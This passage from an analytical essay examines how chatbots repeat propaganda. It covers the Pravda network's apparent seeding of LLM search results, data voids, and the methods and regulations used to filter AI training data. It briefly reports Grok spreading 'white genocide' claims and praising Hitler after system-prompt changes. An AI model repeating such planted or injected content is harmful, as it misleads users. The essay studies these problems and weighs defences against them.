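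Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find little except propaganda. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were replies to narrow questions, which either came from NewsGuard's audit or concerned details that appeared only in Pravda's articles. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if seeding had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

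Seeding should also work best on obscure topics, where planted pages have the least competition, so both explanations predict this pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But automated translation is so cheap that the network's operators don't need to be selective. They can publish everything and let chatbots find it on topics that no better source covers.

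Propagandists can also create a data void by inventing a story, because on its first day the only pages about it will be false. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That result fits both explanations.

None of these audits can measure the effect of seeding, because they can't show what the chatbots would have said if the Pravda network hadn't existed. The network mostly republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a chatbot might have found the same stories there. The evidence on whether volume matters is mixed. The clients that Tang and colleagues studied gained nothing detectable from more articles, but models do favour repeated claims.

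The British think tank Demos has also argued that Russia deliberately planted material for AI models. According to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, Demos found that chatbots accepted the premise of leading questions about made-up stories about one time in six. The post accepts that finding but rejects Demos's conclusion about Russia's intentions. Whether a chatbot accepts a false premise tells us little about who put the story online, or why.

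### Errors from search and errors from training

A chatbot may repeat a false story because it found the story through web search or learned it in training. It may also repeat the story without any source, by accepting the premise of the user's question.

Dates can help to show whether an error came from training data or from search. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said they had. One cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. The article was almost certainly too recent to be in the model's training data, so the error must have come from search. Such an error could disappear as soon as the search returns better pages, though NewsGuard wrote in its headline that propaganda has "infected" AI tools.

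Search can also correct a model. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR's testers asked in mid-July why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The attack was probably too recent to be in their training data, so they must have found accurate reports online.

The Estonian benchmark comes closer to measuring what models learn in training, because the models answered without web search, according to AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and the French company Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third. The grader was also a Claude model and may have scored answers like its own more highly, although disinformation experts had checked its grading. A scale that penalises Russian talking points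 could also penalise true statements that Russia uses.

Neither NPR nor the Estonian institute asked the same questions with search both on and off, which would be an easy way to separate the two kinds of error. If a model answers correctly without search but incorrectly with it, the problem is in the pages it found. If it answers incorrectly only without search, the problem is in what it learned or in its tendency to accept the question's premise. Asking a neutral version of the question would help distinguish those two causes.

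Developers can fix search errors quickly. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. But this fix doesn't help someone who asks about a story NPR didn't test. A blocklist of sites covers more questions, but NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains.

FDD wants AI companies to rank state-aligned media lower and label it in citations. Labels seem safer, because they warn the reader without hiding a source that may be the best one for the question. Ranking these outlets lower helps only if the chatbot can read something better, and FDD cites a study that found 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. Paying those publishers for access might reduce chatbots' reliance on state-aligned media more than ranking outlets such as Al Jazeera lower.

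When no reliable source has covered a story, the chatbot should say so. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn the chatbot when a query falls into a data void. They also recommend more support for journalism that would fill the gap. Fact-checks can help too. A chatbot can find them as soon as they appear, and Wack and other researchers found that they may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

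Fixing errors from training requires changing the training data or doing further post-training, which takes longer. Better search results may hide such an error without removing it, so it could return whenever the model answers without searching. Developers also need to check for these errors in more than one language. NPR, FDD and Alyukov and colleagues asked questions in English, so they couldn't detect a slant like the one Waight and colleagues found in Chinese.

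## Who decides what counts as misinformation?

A developer who wants to filter out state propaganda has to decide whether Al Jazeera counts. FDD says it does, while editors of the English Wikipedia rate it generally reliable. Whichever view the developer takes, it will affect answers for millions of people who don't know that anyone made the decision. This suggests an argument against fighting misinformation in this way at all:

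1. A filter or norm against falsehood needs someone to judge what is false.
2. Any judge will sometimes be wrong, and a government or company may take over the role for its own ends.
3. A chatbot repeats the judge's mistakes to everyone who asks.
4. So appointing a judge could do more harm than the misinformation would.

Some methods don't require a developer to decide whether a text is true, such as removing copies of a press release or labeling a page with its publisher's name. But to remove a false story that many people have written up separately, someone has to decide that it is false.

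The people who judge what counts as misinformation also make mistakes and can come under government control. A panel of geneticists in 1940 would have rejected the correct number of human chromosomes, and a Soviet panel on misinformation would have removed the truth about the Katyn massacre.

How far a mistake spreads depends on how many independent judges there are. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions and each gets 10 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, we should expect both to be wrong on one question and exactly one to be wrong on 18. Someone who asked both would notice the conflict on those 18. But if both developers rely on the same blocklist and the same fact-checkers, the chatbots may give the same 10 wrong answers, and comparing them won't reveal the mistakes.

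Even if all this is right, the conclusion also depends on what happens when nobody judges the text. In that case, whoever publishes the most shapes the model's answers, and on Chinese politics that is often the Chinese government.

### Tools that also suit a censor

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are also useful to censors. A developer who can train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can use the same technique to make it refuse questions about a massacre. They compare three places where someone can intervene. The last column covers hidden instructions to the model and programs that block its answers:

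| | Filtering pretraining data | Post-training | Control while the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

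By their account, China uses all three. Chinese companies use lists of forbidden keywords to filter training data, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. The internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the party. *Financial Times* journalists also saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

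The comparison leaves out how easily users can notice each method. The journalists knew that an answer had been blocked because they had already seen it. Even after an ordinary refusal, a user can infer that there may be something to look up elsewhere. A model whose training data omits an event will answer without mentioning it, so filtering the training data, the deepest form of control, may also be the hardest to detect.

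Ball and Hackemann don't want researchers to stop, and they discuss the objection that governments can censor without these methods, as China does by banning foreign models. Censors also had keyword lists long before language models. Better classifiers would help a censor remove viewpoints and not just words, so publishing them has some downside. But this doesn't count against filtering for honest purposes, because a developer in Riga who decides not to filter propaganda doesn't prevent censors in Beijing from using filters.

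Companies can misuse these methods too. Ball and Hackemann cite Musk's promises to "fix" answers from Grok that he disliked, and Grok's claims in 2025 about a "white genocide" in South Africa. A few lines of text were enough to produce those claims, which Ball and Hackemann describe as deliberate but xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt.

### Open and hidden selection

Developers can reply that every corpus is already selected. Even ordinary quality filters discard most of the web, and somebody chose the examples of good text used to build them. On this view, developers can't avoid selecting text, but they can choose whether to do it openly.

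This rebuts the claim that an unfiltered model would be neutral, but it doesn't show that all selection is equally dangerous. A minister who wants to hide a scandal could gain a great deal from a rule that removes false claims about the government, if he can influence who decides which claims are false. A rule that removes pages with fewer than 50 words wouldn't help him.

Openness helps people catch mistakes. After the South Africa episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. When Grok praised Hitler two months later, outsiders could read its new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI soon removed that instruction. A training filter is harder to inspect. Its developer would need to publish the blocklist, the rules, and a random sample of the removed documents so that others could estimate how much good text the filter had removed. TildeOpen's developers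 described the topics they removed, but not how many of the removed documents were propaganda.

Publishing a blocklist also tells propagandists which sites to abandon. That cost seems small for a network that keeps registering new domains anyway.

Openness alone isn't enough, since China's main censorship rules are public. Ball and Hackemann count it as misuse when control serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have "no visibility into, or recourse against, those decisions". Recourse is harder to provide than visibility. A historian who finds her article in the sample of removed documents needs to be able to complain to someone who can restore it.

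### Capture and ossification

Evans and colleagues favour standards of truthfulness for AI, but warn that political interests could capture the institutions behind those standards and use them for propaganda or censorship. They also warn that the institutions could ossify by accident, so that no one could correct their idea of what is true. Early decisions matter because the first standards could last for decades, as constitutions do.

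"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) describes two kinds of institution. Adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements when someone challenges them, and certification bodies would assess whether a system is truthful in general. Either industry or government could set the standards. The aim would be to prevent egregious untruths, not to make all AI systems agree.

They also suggest three safeguards:

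- Developers should let AI systems propose alternative views, and encourage them to do so, as long as the systems remain truthful.
- Adjudicators should not be strongly bound by precedent.
- The rules should not be allowed to affect people's own freedom of speech unduly.

Under the first safeguard, a chatbot in early 1956 could have reported that two researchers had just counted 46 chromosomes, as long as it added that textbooks still gave the number as 48. Weak precedent would have let an adjudicator that had upheld the textbook number reverse that ruling within the year.

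Weak precedent has disadvantages too. Developers would find it harder to predict which statements will get them into trouble, and might make their chatbots hedge more. A new government could also appoint friendly adjudicators who reverse sound decisions. These safeguards therefore protect better against ossification than against capture. Protection from capture depends more on who appoints the adjudicators and whether anyone can appeal to a court.

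### What the United States requires

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

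The order applies only to what the government buys. To some extent it favours open over hidden selection, because a company can meet the rule on ideological judgements by disclosing them, for example by showing the agency its system prompt.

One of the order's examples, an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures, is a real failure of accuracy. But the order also counts incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI. Whether employers discriminate without realising it is partly a question for research. A company that wants to keep its contracts has a reason to avoid reporting that research, even if the evidence is good. The order doesn't specify what makes information "reliable", or who decides when the evidence contradicts the administration's position.

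The guidance that followed in December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), leaves out the words "such as DEI" when it restates the principles. It required agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026, and expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. Every seller of a language model must supply four things:

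- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data;
- resources that help customers use the model;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or an account of what the developer did in training to make answers factual. They may also ask about any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The guidance doesn't list changes made to please the US government, and it doesn't set a test of truth or a pass mark.

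Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that sellers evaluate themselves and that users' complaints go to the seller. The guidance does require agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations, but it provides no similar option for members of the public who get a wrong answer from an agency's chatbot. Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. That may be true of prediction alone, but some models give false answers much less often than others, so an agency could still compare them.

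Hickok's strongest example is Grok. She belongs to a coalition of civil society groups that asked the government to stop using it, citing its output about South Africa and output that cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. According to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*, the coalition has more than 30 members and sent its third letter in February 2026. Hickok writes that by late March the government had taken no action against Grok and was expanding its use. The coalition has an agenda of its own, but Holocaust denial is a clear violation of "historical accuracy", and those who wrote the rule should at least explain why it didn't apply.

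Under the latest rules, the government can now test models itself. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has a new contract clause that takes effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause drops an earlier draft's ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. They must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may run automated tests for truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

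This partly meets Hickok's complaint about sellers assessing their own products, but it lets the government judge compliance without defining what is prohibited. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The clause also overrides a contractor's own conflicting policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come.

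The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the two principles is mandatory, but that each part of the department can adapt the contract language to the risks of each purchase. So the army and the navy could hold the same model to different standards of truth.

### China and the European Union

China regulates the training data itself. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use data from lawful sources and to take effective steps to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They also require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and, as Ball and Hackemann note, forbid content "harming the nation's image".

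In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that adds numerical thresholds. Developers must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". They must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. A national standard that built on this document took effect in November 2025.

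These percentages don't measure truth. "Illegal" content includes rumours, but also incitement to subvert the state, which can cover accurate reports. A website that carefully documents the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could fail the 5% test because it is accurate. The rules specify political offences in detail but offer no test of whether a document is true, so a developer who must satisfy both requirements knows that the regulator can check only the political one.

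Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10% for large companies), but not whether any of the text is true.

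With such a list, a journalist could find out whether a model had learned from a big propaganda site, but not from a small one. She would also miss most copies of state news, since all kinds of other sites reprint it. And she would learn little about what the filters removed, because the list covers only what went in. Ball and Hackemann suggest giving independent auditors access to training data and methods, which would help them check both what a model learned from and what was filtered out.

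They also warn that a developer may apply the strictest country's rules to all its users because that's cheaper than building a separate model for each market. This could happen with American purchasing rules as well as Chinese censorship. A disclosure rule carries less of this risk, because publishing a list of websites in Europe doesn't change how the model answers users in Brazil.

### Who would have caught the mistake about COVID-19?

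When the World Health Organization announced in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, there was already some evidence that it was. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Washington state had met for a rehearsal. Fifty-three of them fell ill and two died. Health officials published the details in May, and so many cases were hard to explain by droplets and shared surfaces alone. Soon after the 239 scientists made their appeal in July, the organisation conceded that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it didn't plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021.

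Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "airborne." Many infection control specialists reserved the word for diseases such as measles, whose particles can stay in the air for hours. But whether to open a window didn't depend on the definition.

In May 2020 YouTube banned videos about the spread of the virus that contradicted the World Health Organization or local health authorities. Read literally, that rule covered a lecture by any of the 239 scientists. If today's chatbots had existed then, and their developers had used the same rule to filter training data, who could have detected the error, and who could have corrected it?

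**Developers** could have corrected the error fastest, because they can rewrite a system prompt in an hour and may still have the pages their filters removed. But they had no special ability to detect it, and repeating official advice would have been the safest commercial choice.

Regulators could have made every developer correct the error, but a regulator that took official guidance as its standard would have penalised correct answers well into 2021. Government regulators also depend on the health agencies whose advice would be in question.

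**Independent evaluators** can test a chatbot without the developer's help. But if they had taken their answer key from the World Health Organization in March 2020, they would have marked the false claim that COVID-19 was not airborne as correct. They could have done better, without knowing how the virus spreads, by checking whether the evidence justified such a confident claim. Scientists had known about the virus for only three months and didn't have the evidence to rule out airborne spread, so a flat denial was too confident, even if it had turned out to be true.

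A community like Wikipedia's can correct an article in minutes and argues in public, so outsiders can see which objections it has considered. Its medical sourcing rules favour official bodies and published reviews, which would have slowed corrections on whether COVID-19 is airborne. But editors can attribute a claim to its source, and so can a chatbot. "The World Health Organization says that the virus is not airborne" was true in March 2020, and by July an editor could have added that 239 scientists disagreed.

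Competing models would have helped only if their developers followed different rules. Ball and Hackemann compare a variety of models to a variety of newspapers, and cite other researchers who call this approach "neutrality through diversity". A user who got two different answers in May 2020 would have learned that the question was open. But with competition, some developers would also offer a chatbot that agreed with people who thought the virus was a hoax, and many of those people would choose it.

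This case does not mean that a system should side with dissenters. In the same months, a small group of doctors insisted that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cured COVID-19. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised its emergency use in hospitals in March 2020, then withdrew the authorisation in June, after a large British trial had found no benefit. A chatbot that sided with whoever challenged the experts would have been right about airborne transmission, but it would also have endorsed hydroxychloroquine. To judge both claims correctly, it needed to compare the evidence from the choir's rehearsal with the evidence for droplets, and the doctors' anecdotes with the trial.

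Most of the people who detected the error about airborne spread were aerosol specialists outside the body that made it. None of the five institutions would have had their expertise, but any of them could have given these specialists a way to object. To allow objections to a training filter, the developer has to keep each removed document with the date and reason for its removal. Once an objection succeeds, the developer can find everything it removed for contradicting the old advice and restore it before training the next model. Until then, the chatbot can find the new evidence through web search, unless someone has applied the same filter there.
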